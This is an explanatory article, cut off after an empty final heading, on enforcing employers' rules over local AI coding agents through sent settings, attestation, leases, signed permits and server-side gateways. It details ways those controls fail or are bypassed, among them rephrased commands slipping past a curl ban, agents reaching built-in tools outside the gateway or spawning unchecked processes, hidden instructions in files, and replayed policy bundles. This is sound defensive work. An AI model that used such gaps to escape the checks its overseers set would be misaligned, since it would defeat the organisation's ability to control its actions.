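# Remote policy enforcement on local AI systems: what it can guarantee and how that can be checked

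## What remote policy enforcement is and who has to trust whom

Remote policy enforcement means holding an AI system that runs on one party's hardware to rules that another party keeps elsewhere. The rule-maker may be the company that built the system, the user's employer, or a government. A provider that offers a model as a cloud service sees every request and can refuse any of them. Enforcement is harder for a local AI system, which is a model or agent on hardware that its user or customer holds, such as a laptop, a company server or a customer's data centre. A refusal then has to come from something on that machine, or from something that the machine needs and the rule-maker can withhold.

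Most of the techniques come from ordinary computer security, where companies have long managed machines used outside their premises. AI agents complicate this because the software being restricted can itself find ways around the rules.

### A laptop with two rules

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a company laptop. The agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, write code and run commands on its own. The model is stored on the laptop's disk and needs no network. The employer forbids the agent to read the folder named "secrets", which holds passwords and keys, or to send data outside the company. Both rules are kept on a policy server, a remote service that stores rules and either sends them out or answers requests for permission.

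Products close to this already exist. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, documentation for administrators of the coding agent Claude Code, includes a sample configuration that denies all reads under a secrets folder and all use of curl, a common command for moving data over a network. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes similar requirements for its agent Codex, which falls back to a compliant value when a developer's own setting conflicts with a requirement. Both agents run on the developer's machine but normally call a model in the maker's cloud, which gives the maker a means of control that nobody has over the fully local agent in the example.

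Denying curl only weakly enforces "no data outside", since an agent can open a connection with many other programs. A list of permitted destinations enforces it better. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a way to lock that list so that only administrators' entries count. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own policy for Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

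Enforcing a policy requires a decision point, which determines whether the policy allows an action, and an enforcement point, which lets the action through or blocks it. This division is central to *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide by the US standards agency NIST to networks where no machine is trusted automatically. The two components can run in one program or on separate machines.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual preprint without experiments, argues that writing a rule into a model's instructions makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't stop the action if the model attempts it anyway. It also argues that the decision point, which judges whether an action is allowed, must take the agent's earlier steps into account. Reading a customer database or sending an email may be harmless by itself, but an agent that reads the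 database and then sends an email may have leaked the data. The paper's decision function therefore takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next action and a record shared across all the company's agents, and returns the probability that the action breaks a rule. Ordinary access permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of action, so they cannot catch this kind of leak.

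The employer can connect the laptop to the policy server in three ways.

The server can send the rules to the laptop, which then acts as both the decision point and the enforcement point. Claude Code, for example, fetches its settings at startup, checks for changes every hour and keeps a local copy. Decisions are quick and need no connection, but the rules are only as recent as the last successful fetch, and the whole mechanism is on a machine in somebody else's possession.

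The laptop can request the server's approval before each action. NIST describes a case much like the example, in which an employee's laptop requests access to the personnel database. A small program on the laptop passes the request to the policy server. If the server approves, it sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database, and it can close that channel later, for instance when the session times out. This enforcement is strong because the gateway is on the company's side. The secrets folder, however, is on the laptop's own disk with no gateway in front of it, so the server can decide whether to allow access, but the blocking still has to happen on the laptop. A company gateway can block outgoing data only if all of the laptop's traffic has to pass through it.

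The laptop can instead hold a lease, which is a permit that expires. The server grants permission for, say, eight hours or a thousand actions, and the agent stops when that runs out unless the server renews it. The server can then withdraw permission without contacting the laptop, by not renewing the lease. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's framework for proving a machine's state to a distant party, describes a related mechanism. A timer in a protected part of the device forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh confirmation that the system is healthy. The timer is meant to defeat malware that keeps control of a device by preventing restarts.

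Companies can mix these, with a gateway for the database, say, and sent rules for the local folder.

### Signatures, hashes, challenges and attestation

The laptop verifies that a rule came from the policy server by checking a digital signature. The employer creates two linked keys, keeps one secret (the policy signing key) and installs the other, the public key, on every laptop. The employer computes the signature from the secret key and the text of the policy. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one character of the policy has changed.

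A valid signature doesn't show that a policy is current. An attacker can replay last year's laxer policy to the laptop, and it will pass the check unless it also carries a version number or an expiry date. Freshness is the assurance that a policy or report is current and not a replay of an old one.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. To learn whether the laptop runs the approved version of the agent, a checker only needs to compare the hash of the software the laptop loaded, called a measurement, with the hash of the approved version.

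A modified agent could still send the right hash. Remote attestation prevents this by having the hardware produce the report, rather than the software being checked. Birkholz and colleagues describe measurement in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system before running it, that program measures the core of the operating system, and the core can then measure an application. Each layer's measurement must be stored where that layer cannot alter it. On the laptop, the measurements must extend to the agent and its enforcement point. If they stop at the operating system, they give evidence that the system is unmodified, but not of what the developer then ran on it.

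With the laptop, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The policy server sends the laptop a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once as a challenge.
2. A protected component collects the measurements. This may be a separate security chip or a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.
3. That component signs the measurements and the nonce together, with a key that the rest of the laptop cannot read.
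4. A verifier, which may be the policy server itself or a separate service, checks the signed report.
5. The policy server hands over something the laptop needs, such as a permit or access to the database, or keeps it back.

Attestation doesn't block anything without that last step. Birkholz and colleagues list one use in which a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted AI model only after the customer's device passes attestation, and the customer is one of the possible attackers.

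*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design in which the verifier checks the signature, the measurement and the nonce. The preprint does not test a working system.

The signature must be valid under the chip maker's chain of certificates. Typically the maker has certified a public key whose private half exists only inside that chip, and the verifier follows the chain from the maker's key down to the report. This shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but not that the employer owns the chip. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a company that admits every healthy laptop from the right manufacturer also admits laptops it does not own, so the employer needs a record of its own machines' keys.

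The measurement must match a reference value, which is the hash of software that somebody has approved. Whoever keeps the list of reference values can approve any software, so Bicakci prefers that an independent custodian keep it rather than the organisation under audit.

The nonce must be the one the verifier just sent. A match shows that the chip signed after the verifier sent the challenge, but not when the chip took the measurements. They may date from the last restart, and the machine's state can change right after signing.

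A passing report is evidence that approved software started in a genuine protected environment. Bicakci claims no more than that, and the report is not evidence of the software's quality. If the enforcement point on the laptop doesn't cover one route for outgoing data, its measurement still matches the reference value. The same is true of attested guardrails, which are safety filters whose identity a TEE certifies in this way.

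### Who might break the rules

How useful each arrangement is depends on whom the employer needs protection from. The table lists these parties roughly from the weakest adversary to the strongest and shows, for each, whether the arrangement works only if that party is honest.

| Possible adversary | Server sends rules, laptop applies them | Laptop asks before each action | Laptop holds a permit that lapses |
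|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | No, if the laptop checks signatures and dates | No, though a cut link halts the work | No, though a cut link prevents renewal |
| Careless user | No | No | No |
| User with administrator rights | Yes | Yes for the secrets folder, no for data behind a company gateway | Yes, unless hardware checks the permit |
| Owner with physical access | Yes | Yes for the secrets folder, no for data behind a company gateway | Yes, unless that hardware also resists tampering |
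| The agent itself | Yes, if it can act outside the enforcement point | The same, except at a company gateway | The same, unless hardware checks the permit |
| Whoever controls the policy server | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the next renewal |

An outsider on a café's wireless network can try to read, alter or block the laptop's traffic. Encryption and signatures protect against reading and altering, but not blocking. NIST warns that an attacker could cut off a branch office or a single remote employee from the policy server, or that a hosting company could take the server offline by accident. A careless user approves whatever the agent asks, or turns off its checks to save time. All three arrangements handle this kind of user well, and Anthropic's sample configuration includes a line that stops users from bypassing the checks.

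A developer with administrator rights can replace the program that applies the rules. In *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*, an April 2026 version of the same documentation, Anthropic calls the mechanism "a client-side control" and notes that users with these rights can modify the Claude Code program on unmanaged devices. For companies that have device-management software, Anthropic recommends delivering the rules through it, because the operating system can then protect the settings file from the user. That protection works only while the developer lacks administrator rights. A developer who can set the clock back can also keep using a permit that should have expired, and Birkholz and colleagues observe that many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock.

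Birkholz and colleagues note that a checker may trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same device in other hands, because physical possession allows additional attacks, such as opening the chip, disturbing its power supply, or inferring secrets from the power it draws. In the laptop example, the employer owns the machine and the developer carries it. When a model's maker or a government sets rules for a customer's data centre, the rules apply to the owner.

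The agent's place in the order is debatable because its power depends on what it is allowed to run. If it runs with the developer's rights, it can do whatever the developer can, only faster. Hidden instructions in a file it reads may then make it act against the employer without the developer's knowledge. Kaptein and colleagues separate voluntary compliance, in which the agent consults the decision point but could skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action executes without passing through it. But an agent that can write code may call a tool directly or start a separate process that nothing checks. Kaptein and colleagues concede that enforcement rests on the unproved assumption that the agent stays inside the governed environment.

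Every arrangement requires trust in the policy server. NIST warns that any administrator who can edit the rules can make unapproved changes or mistakes, and that a compromised server could allow access to resources that the rules should block. With Claude Code, whoever controls the server can do more than loosen rules, because the settings can include commands that run on every developer's machine, though Anthropic makes users in interactive sessions approve these first. The laptop's holder also takes a risk, because an attestation report reveals which software and firmware the machine runs, which helps an attacker choose a weak spot. Birkholz and colleagues allow for checks in both directions, so a machine can refuse a new policy until its sender passes attestation.

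### Where the views part

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether to trust a proof from a machine's hardware when the hardware's owner wants to forge it. They also disagree about whether the laptop should carry on under its last rules (fail open) or stop (fail closed) when it loses the link, and about how much damage someone who takes over the policy server can do and what could limit it.

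Some people think settings sent to software on the user's machine are enough for most workplaces, where few users try to get around their employer's controls. Others want a server that the user does not control to make the decisions and, where possible, do the blocking. A third group would keep enforcement on the local machine but run it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), protected hardware that can prove what software it is running. Some proposals would build enforcement into the chip, which would either report its location or stop working without a current permit. Opponents object to remote enforcement itself, because whoever controls the policy server, lawfully or not, also controls other people's machines.

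## The case for settings sent to software on the user's machine

The case for sending rules to the agent's own software assumes that people usually break them by accident. For example, a developer might approve a command without reading it, or not know that the "secrets" folder is off limits. That developer isn't trying to get around the rule, so it only has to be in place when the agent starts. The assumption is plausible, but the makers' documentation gives no figures on how often employees break rules by accident rather than on purpose.

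A check in this position also limits what the agent can do. A language model produces text, and a separate program on the laptop, such as Claude Code, turns that text into file reads and commands. The check covers every request the model makes through the program, including one prompted by instructions hidden in a file. Anthropic also lets employers send standing instructions to the model, but the program still checks permissions while the model follows those instructions. A developer can replace the program, but the model can't unless the rules let it run commands whose effects the check doesn't catch.

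The approach also takes little work to set up. An owner of the company's Claude account enters the rules on a web page, and the machines pick them up automatically. The company has no extra software to install. Anthropic recommends the method for organisations without a system for managing devices and for people on machines the organisation doesn't manage, which would include a contractor's own laptop. The laptop receives the rules when the contractor signs in to the company account. The rules also reach sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, where a rules file on the laptop has no effect.

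### From sign-in to the hourly check

When the developer first starts a newly installed copy of Claude Code, the laptop has no saved copy of the employer's rules. If the developer signs in during that start, the program waits up to five seconds for the rules to download. If they arrive in time, the ban on the secrets folder applies from the first screen. Otherwise, or if the start involves no sign-in, the session opens while the download continues, and the agent runs briefly without the rules. If the download fails, the program continues without them and shows a warning.

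On later launches, the program immediately applies its saved copy of the settings and fetches a fresh one in the background. If the fetch fails, it warns the user and keeps using the saved copy. Most changes found in the hourly check take effect without a restart, but a few, such as a change of default model, apply only at the next launch.

Claude Code waits to apply some saved settings until the server has confirmed them for the current session. These include network proxies, certificate authorities, server addresses and login credentials, which all affect the connection used to download the updated rules. If it applied them immediately, an altered proxy address in the saved copy could redirect the download that would correct it.

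Claude Code also has rules for handling administrators' mistakes. The web page warns about entries that look wrong but still saves them, and the program on the laptop drops what it can't read and applies the rest. If it can't read a setting that has only one restrictive value, it uses that value. According to Anthropic, if it can't read the list of forbidden actions, it also ignores the list of permitted ones, so that a permission never applies without the restrictions that accompany it. But if the setting for the minimum version of Claude Code is invalid, the program ignores it.

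The employer's rules override the developer's own settings files and command-line options, except in a few cases where a stricter value from the developer still applies. Among the employer's own sources, rules from the server rank first, then rules set through the operating system, then a rules file on the machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one rule and ignores nearly everything in the others. An employer that has installed many restrictions on its laptops can therefore switch off most of them by sending one unrelated setting from the web page. Claude Code doesn't warn about this, although a status command lists the sources it skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead. OpenAI's Codex merges them by default, so a lower source fills in any field that the higher ones leave empty.

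### Refusing to start

Employers that won't accept a session running on old or missing rules can use a Claude Code option called forceRemoteSettingsRefresh. It holds each session until the program has fetched the rules afresh, and makes the program exit if the fetch fails. The option is delivered with the rules and kept in the saved copy, so it also applies at the next start. It can't apply at the first start on a new machine unless the employer has set it there by another route. With the option on, nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's server is unreachable. Sign-in commands are exempt, because an expired login may be what made the fetch fail.

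On machines with a stored Team or Enterprise login, Anthropic can require the organisation's settings before a session starts, even if the employer hasn't chosen to. When it does, a developer whose sign-in has expired has to sign in again, and a machine with neither the settings nor a recent saved copy can't open a session.

Claude Code doesn't download settings from Anthropic when it uses a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. Companies that get Claude this way can instead run a Claude apps gateway, their own server that distributes the settings. Claude Code exits if it can't reach the gateway at startup, even without the special option. But if an hourly refresh fails, the session continues under the rules it already has, whether they came from the gateway or from Anthropic's server. With a strict startup check, the employer therefore knows that a session began under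 current rules, but not that a session left open for days has received later changes.

Carrying on under old rules may do less harm than it seems for a product like Claude Code, since a laptop that can't reach Anthropic's servers usually can't reach the model either. But an agent whose model is stored on the laptop can work under old rules all week without contacting anyone.

### Where the control doesn't hold

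Anthropic describes server-managed settings as a "client-side control, not a security boundary". The April 2026 version of the documentation warned about users with administrator rights. The current version adds that users without those rights can get around the settings on a device their company doesn't manage.

Anthropic lists several conditions in which the settings fail. The user may be running a modified program or a version that predates the feature. The session may fall outside the policy because the user has signed in under another organisation or chosen another company's service to supply the model. Somebody may have edited or deleted the saved copy, though the next successful download repairs most of that damage. The server may be unreachable, or somebody may be intercepting the traffic and changing the rules on the way. Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't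 cover a developer who calls the same model from another tool.

Several of these gaps can arise without ill intent, which matters because the argument for these settings is about honest mistakes. An automated job may use an API key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for software developers. The Console account is a separate organisation from the company's Team or Enterprise account, so rules set for the company's account don't reach the job. Sessions in Cowork, another mode of the Claude desktop app, also don't fetch the rules from the web page, even when the user signs in with a company account.

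The sample rule against curl has a gap of the same kind. It matches the text of the command as the model usually writes it, so a model that happens to phrase the command differently gets past it. A list of permitted destinations in the sandbox, a confined environment for running commands, doesn't depend on the wording. For users who sign in under other organisations, Anthropic points to a control on the company's network rather than on the laptop.

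The case for sending settings to software on the user's machine is strongest when a developer in an ordinary session would follow the rules if reminded of them. It is weaker where nobody has checked that the session receives any rules.

### What device management adds

Many companies manage their laptops with mobile device management (MDM). They enrol each machine with a central service, and the operating system then accepts configuration from that service. Claude Code can read its rules from a macOS configuration profile, from a machine-wide part of the Windows registry (where Windows stores settings), or from a file in a system folder.

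Besides protecting the rules from the user, device management closes some of the gaps above. The rules are on the machine before anyone opens Claude Code, so they cover the first launch from the start. They also apply when the session uses another model provider, a case in which Claude Code skips the download. An administrator can also specify which organisation a developer must sign in to.

A user with administrator rights can undo that protection, so management tools can restore the rules on a schedule, as Anthropic notes. A modified copy of the program can ignore the rules wherever they are stored. Enrolment also loses part of the appeal of server settings, since a contractor may not want a client's management software on a personal laptop. Rules on the device don't reach sessions in Anthropic's cloud, so Anthropic advises companies that use both local and cloud sessions to configure both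 device and server settings.

A mistake can still remove the rules. Claude Code refuses to start if its rules file contains garbled text. But if the file is valid and the operating system denies the program permission to read it, and no other administrator-controlled source supplies rules, every session starts without them. An ordinary interactive user has to run a diagnostic command to find out. *Managed settings*, the data company Snowflake's documentation for its desktop agent, describes a more cautious design in which a malformed or unreadable rules file puts the agent into a restricted mode that denies actions by default.

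### Two other designs

OpenAI offers a similar mechanism for Codex and describes its delivery as "best-effort". When a user signs in under a Business or Enterprise plan, Codex looks for a saved copy of the company's requirements that is signed, unexpired and tied to the same account. If it finds none, it requests them from OpenAI's service, trying several times. If every attempt fails, it runs without the cloud requirements, and only restrictions the company has installed on the machine apply.

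An expired lease removes one of the agent's permissions, but when a saved set of restrictions expires and the server is unreachable, the restrictions stop applying. A laptop that has been offline for a long time can therefore run Codex under looser rules than one that lost its connection this morning. Claude Code, by default, keeps applying its saved rules through network failures.

The signature on the saved copy stops casual editing. But if Codex signs the copy after downloading it, the signing key is inside a program the user holds, and a determined user could extract it. Codex can also apply different sandbox rules to different machines based on their host names, but OpenAI tells administrators not to treat a host name as authenticated proof of a device's identity.

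When Codex runs natively on Windows, a company's ban on reading a folder, such as the secrets folder, applies to the agent's direct file tools but not to shell commands the agent runs. An employer that tests the ban by asking the agent to open a file could wrongly conclude that the agent can't read the folder.

Open Policy Agent, which despite its name is not an AI agent, is a general-purpose engine that other programs can consult for policy decisions. If an AI agent's tools consulted it, the tools would still have to do the blocking. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* explains that each running copy of the engine asks a server at short intervals (every ten to twenty seconds in the sample configuration) for a new bundle, which is a compressed archive of rules and data. The engine applies the new bundle without a restart.

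An operator can sign the bundle with a signature that covers a list of its files and a hash for each. The engine verifies the signature with a public key that the operator gave it by a separate route, then checks that the list matches the files in the bundle and recomputes every hash. If any check fails, the engine keeps its current rules and reports the failure. This protects against the interception Anthropic warns about.

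Bundle signing is optional in Open Policy Agent, and an engine activates unsigned bundles if its operator hasn't set up signature checking. A signature can include the time of signing, but the engine doesn't use that time in verification, so an attacker could replay an old bundle.

The table shows what each product does if it can't reach its policy server when it starts.

| Product | Saved copy of the rules on the machine | No saved copy |
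|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default (unless Anthropic requires the settings) | Starts under the saved rules | Starts without the server's rules |
| Claude Code with the option to exit | Exits | Exits only if the option is already on the machine by another route |
| Claude Code with a company gateway | Exits | Exits |
| Codex | Uses the copy until it expires | Starts without the cloud requirements |
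| Open Policy Agent | Loads the saved bundle, if the operator turned saving on | Has no downloaded rules until the server answers |

### What an administrator can check from a distance

For Claude Code, the most direct check is to ask the laptop's user to run two commands, as Anthropic suggests. One shows which source of rules is in force. The other reports whether the download succeeded, failed or never took place, and lists any entries the program dropped. This is a good way to find a file in the wrong folder or a blocked connection, but it won't expose a user who has evaded the rules and wants to keep evading them.

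Anthropic also offers companies an audit log of changes to the rules. Each entry records the account and device behind the change and refers to the old and new values, but it doesn't show whether a given laptop applied the change. A company can also have Claude Code log edits to the settings files on the laptop. That logging doesn't run when rules arrive from the server, and it can't block a change to the managed rules.

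The records for Codex may be less complete. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*, guidance from a security vendor, quotes OpenAI as saying that its Compliance API, which provides records of use, doesn't cover Codex in local environments. A company can configure Codex to send activity data to its own collector, but this setting is in a file of defaults that users can change during a session. PromptArmor therefore suggests adding a hook, a script that Codex runs automatically, to the enforced requirements.

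Open Policy Agent has fuller reporting that doesn't require asking the user. Each running copy can send a central service its identifier, its version, the revision of the policy bundle in force, and the times it last requested a new bundle and last did so successfully. An operator can then see which copies are still using old rules and which have stopped reporting.

These reports all come from the software whose behaviour is in question. A modified copy can send the current revision number while it applies other rules or none, just as a modified agent can send the hash of the approved version. A report of a problem is worth acting on, because few people would fake one, but a report of compliance is much weaker evidence if the user has a reason to deceive. The policy server's own record of who downloaded the rules is harder to forge from the laptop, but it shows only that the rules were delivered.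 A modified program can download them every hour and ignore them.

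## The case for deciding on a server the user does not control

The developer in the laptop example can defeat the employer's rules by replacing the program that applies them. People who favour deciding on a server would instead have a server run by the employer judge each action. The tool, database or service that carries out the action would do so only with the server's approval. The developer could still alter the agent, but that would only change the requests it sends.

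Language models don't reliably refuse attacks, which is another reason to move the decision to a server. Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios in *aiAuthZ*, a preprint about a gateway that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine. The scenarios came from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks provoking failures in live agents, for instance by posing as an agent's owner. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half the attacks. Kodathala argues that a permission check inside the agent's own program doesn't solve this, because an attacker who controls the program also controls the check.

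### From a proposal to a signed permit

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint about a control system from Fatmi's company, describes the steps in detail. Suppose the agent on the laptop tries to deploy a new version of the company's payments service.

1. The agent proposes the action, in plain words or as a structured call to a tool.
2. Faramesh translates the proposal into a standard form, with fields for who is acting, the system, the operation, the resource, the settings and how much the action could affect. The agent's reasons drop out. "Deploy the payments service to production" and a structured request to "release" the same service to the same place produce identical forms.
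3. Faramesh computes a hash of the form.
4. The decision point judges the form under the current rules and returns permit, defer or deny. A deferred action waits, for example until a manager approves it.
5. If the answer is permit, Faramesh signs a permit that contains the hash and can carry an expiry time.
6. The tool that would do the deployment checks the permit against the action and runs only if they match.

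Fatmi writes the decision as a function B(A, P, S), where A is the action in standard form, P is the set of rules and S is the state of the system, such as how much a team has spent today. The same three inputs always give the same answer. A manager's approval therefore changes S, and the decision point evaluates the action again before it can go ahead. Each log entry identifies all three inputs, so an auditor can later work out how a stricter rule would have treated last month's actions without repeating any of them.

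The standard form addresses the weakness of the sample rule against curl, which a model can get past by phrasing the command differently. The hash stops an agent from using approval for one email to send another. But translating actions into the standard form is hard to get right. A refund has a few known fields, whereas a shell command can be written in countless ways, and no program can decide in general whether two scripts do the same thing. Kaptein and colleagues also point out that a script the agent runs as one step can contain violations that the decision point never detects.

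Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 workstation with simulated tools and 256 rules. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. Fatmi then tried to bypass the permit by calling a tool directly, reaching it through different software, and reusing an old permit for a new action. Each method failed in all 10,000 attempts.

Fatmi built the test tools to reject any request without a permit, and they did. This shows that the check works when a tool performs it, but the design assumes that a company's real tools will perform it. Another reported figure is hard to reconcile with this result. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that were executed without a valid permit, and reports it as 0.9987 with the bypass attempts included. Taken literally, this means that about 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit.

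The prototype's decision point ran on the same machine as the tools. Fatmi would also let it run inside the agent's own program and claims the same guarantees there, but acknowledges that this assumes an honest host. An employer who doesn't trust the laptop can't assume that, and needs the decision point on a separate server.

Moving only the decision to a server isn't enough if the agent still enforces it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) traces a customer-support agent's attempt to email a summary to an outside party. A policy service refuses any type of action it doesn't recognise and records the attempt so that an operator can define the new type. It also checks on every request whether someone has switched the agent off, so revocation takes effect at the agent's next request rather than when its credentials expire. But the decision then "returns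 to the agent, which proceeds or does not", so an agent modified to ignore refusals would proceed anyway.

The design in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires that no call run without an "allow", but leaves the platform to enforce this. If that platform is a program on the user's laptop, the user can replace it. The enforcement point therefore has to be out of the user's reach, as well as the server that makes the decision.

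### Keeping the keys off the laptop

The employer can achieve this by withholding something that the action needs, such as a key. Most online services accept a request from anyone who presents the right key, so an agent can use a key stored on the laptop without going through the policy server. The employer can prevent this by keeping the key on a server that adds it only to approved requests. In the laptop example, the "secrets" folder would then hold no passwords or keys, and the rule against reading it would matter much less.

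*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare that includes a proxy of this kind. An audit of the organisation's agents had found keys scattered through start-up scripts, project files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. In the new design, each agent sends its requests to the proxy, a small program running beside it that adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. The proxy also limits the frequency, destination and size of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy within those limits but doesn't get the key.

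*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) narrows the agent's power further. The agent asks a broker for permission to make one kind of request, such as a chat request to one address with a body that fits a fixed structure. The broker checks the details, adds the key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the response. For remote logins, the broker runs the command itself from an approved template, after checking that the machine at the other end has the expected identity. Jin and colleagues chose this over letting the agent use a signing service, because it is hard to limit what the agent does with one.

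Their broker runs on the same machine as the agent, and their threat model excludes attackers with full control of that machine, which a developer with administrator rights has. Kodathala's gateway instead keeps the rules, the users' keys and the services' secrets on a host for which the agent has no credentials.

That gateway also has to establish who is asking. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway. When the user sends the agent a message, software on the user's side computes a code from the key, the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway checks the code and rejects messages whose time is off by more than five minutes or whose nonce has already been used. Every tool call must then cite the user's latest verified message. A document that claims "the owner has approved this" gives the agent no added authority, because that authority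 comes only from the verified user.

This doesn't help much when the hidden instructions reach an agent that is working for the owner. The agent then acts with the owner's authority, limited only by rules such as those on recipients and file paths. Kodathala also assumes that users' keys stay secret. If the key is on the laptop and the agent runs with the developer's rights, the agent may be able to read it and sign messages in the developer's name. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping keys inside hardware and having a person approve individual actions, which can be done from another device.

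With the gateway in place, none of the eight attacks succeeded against any of the 15 models. Kodathala also ran the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public test of agents under attack. The gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. A defence that marks untrusted text for the model let two attacks through. The gateway blocked all nine cases taken from the earlier study of live agents, while a rule check without verified identities blocked four. Kodathala built the gateway, selected the cases and is so far the only person to report results for it.

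The results also depend on the agent having no other way to act. Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without going through the gateway. An employer can switch these tools off and block other network routes, but a developer with administrator rights can switch them back on.

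The developer can't make the company's database accept a connection that didn't come through the gateway. The strongest version of the design therefore puts the final check at the resource, as in NIST's example of a gateway in front of the personnel database. The resource must verify more than the agent's identity. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth 2.1, a common standard for granting software limited access, confirms that an agent's token is valid and covers the requested type of access. It doesn't stop an attacker from tricking an authenticated agent into using that access on the wrong target. Requiring a permit for each particular action, as Faramesh's tools do, gives an attacker much less opportunity to do this.

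### Rules that depend on earlier steps and other agents

Some rules can't be applied without knowing what has already happened. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory business separate from its trading business. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they can carry information across the barrier between the two businesses. To catch this, the decision point needs a record that covers both agents. Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared ledger that lists, for each active task, the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the barriers it has touched and the work it has passed to other agents.

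Their rule for outgoing data shows how the ledger affects a decision. If an agent has read data with a sensitivity level of 3 out of 5, any attempt to send data outside the company scores 0.6 (3 divided by 5). The decision point then combines the scores from all its rules into v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, where each π is one rule's estimate of the probability of a violation. Three rules that each return 0.2 give a combined score of 0.49, which could be enough to block an action that no single rule would block.

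Nobody yet has enough data on actual violations to calibrate these scores as probabilities, so Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, treats them as indications of severity in a similar system it has built. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that an agent doesn't plan its steps to stay under the thresholds, an assumption they call fragile.

The same need for a shared record arises when one agent delegates work to another with wider access. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set rules for what the receiving agent may do. It can use only tools that both agents' permissions allow, it works under the stricter of their security profiles, and it inherits the budget limits and any human approval requirement. In their own evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of rule violations, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

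A laptop can keep a history of its own agent's actions, although a developer could erase it. It has no information about what agents on other laptops have done unless it can read a shared record. This is a strong argument for a central decision point, but the shared record also has to be correct when the action takes effect.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, show how a correct check can still lead to a violation. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. The decision point checks both requests while the total is still 9 and approves both, so the team ends the day at 11. Peng and Wu call this stale authorisation. Their proposed system, MasuGate, locks the part of the record that a rule depends on, then checks the rule and makes the transfer before releasing the lock. The outcome must be the same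 as if the transfers had run one at a time in some order, each checked against the record as it stood before that transfer.

Peng and Wu tested a prototype of MasuGate on a single computer with an ordinary database. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget large enough for 50. The policy engine Cedar, which received the current total as part of each request, let through about 81 on average. MasuGate let through exactly 50. In a simulated purchasing process with scripted agents and no language models, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed an average of 71.6 purchases per run, of which 59.0 were valid. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6, all valid.

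Locking also takes time. When the transfers themselves took almost no time, MasuGate handled 88.9 per second, about 13% fewer than a system that processed everything one at a time. When each transfer involved 10 milliseconds of work, MasuGate handled 86.4 per second and the other system 52.7, because MasuGate could overlap transfers on separate budgets.

Human approval makes the problem worse, because another purchase can use up the budget while a manager is deciding. In Peng and Wu's test of this case, checking the budget again after approval prevented overspending but cancelled every approved transfer. Reserving the money before approval let all of them go through. But with 64 teams, only 12.4% of the unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait.

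Peng and Wu's guarantee holds only if every change to the record passes through MasuGate, so an administrator's script that writes directly to the database can break it. Outside services usually can't join a database lock, and Peng and Wu leave handling them to future work.

The company can enforce a total budget locally by dividing it in advance. If each laptop holds a lease for 1 credit a day, no laptop needs to know what the others have spent. This works if the laptop can't reset its own counter, but any share it doesn't use can't be used by the others. Dividing in advance doesn't work for the bank's information barrier, because what one agent may do depends on what another has just read.

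### The delay from asking each time

An agent that must ask permission before every action has to wait for each decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a typical agent action takes from about 100 milliseconds to several seconds, mostly for the model and the tool. Its reference implementation reached each decision in a few millionths of a second, but the decision point was close to the agent. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds of added delay per decision, which can't include a trip to a distant server, since light takes longer than that to travel ten kilometres. Fatmi's figure of 2.24 milliseconds also leaves out the network.

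These tests show that judging an action takes little time, but they don't show how long the whole exchange would take from a laptop on a slow hotel connection. Extra checks add delay. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives tens of milliseconds for issuing a short-lived credential and tens to hundreds for a live check of the machine's condition. This delay hardly matters when an agent sends one email, but it adds up when an agent makes hundreds of quick file reads. If the server doesn't answer, Faramesh refuses or postpones the action, which keeps the rule enforced but stops the work.

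### Work that never reaches the server

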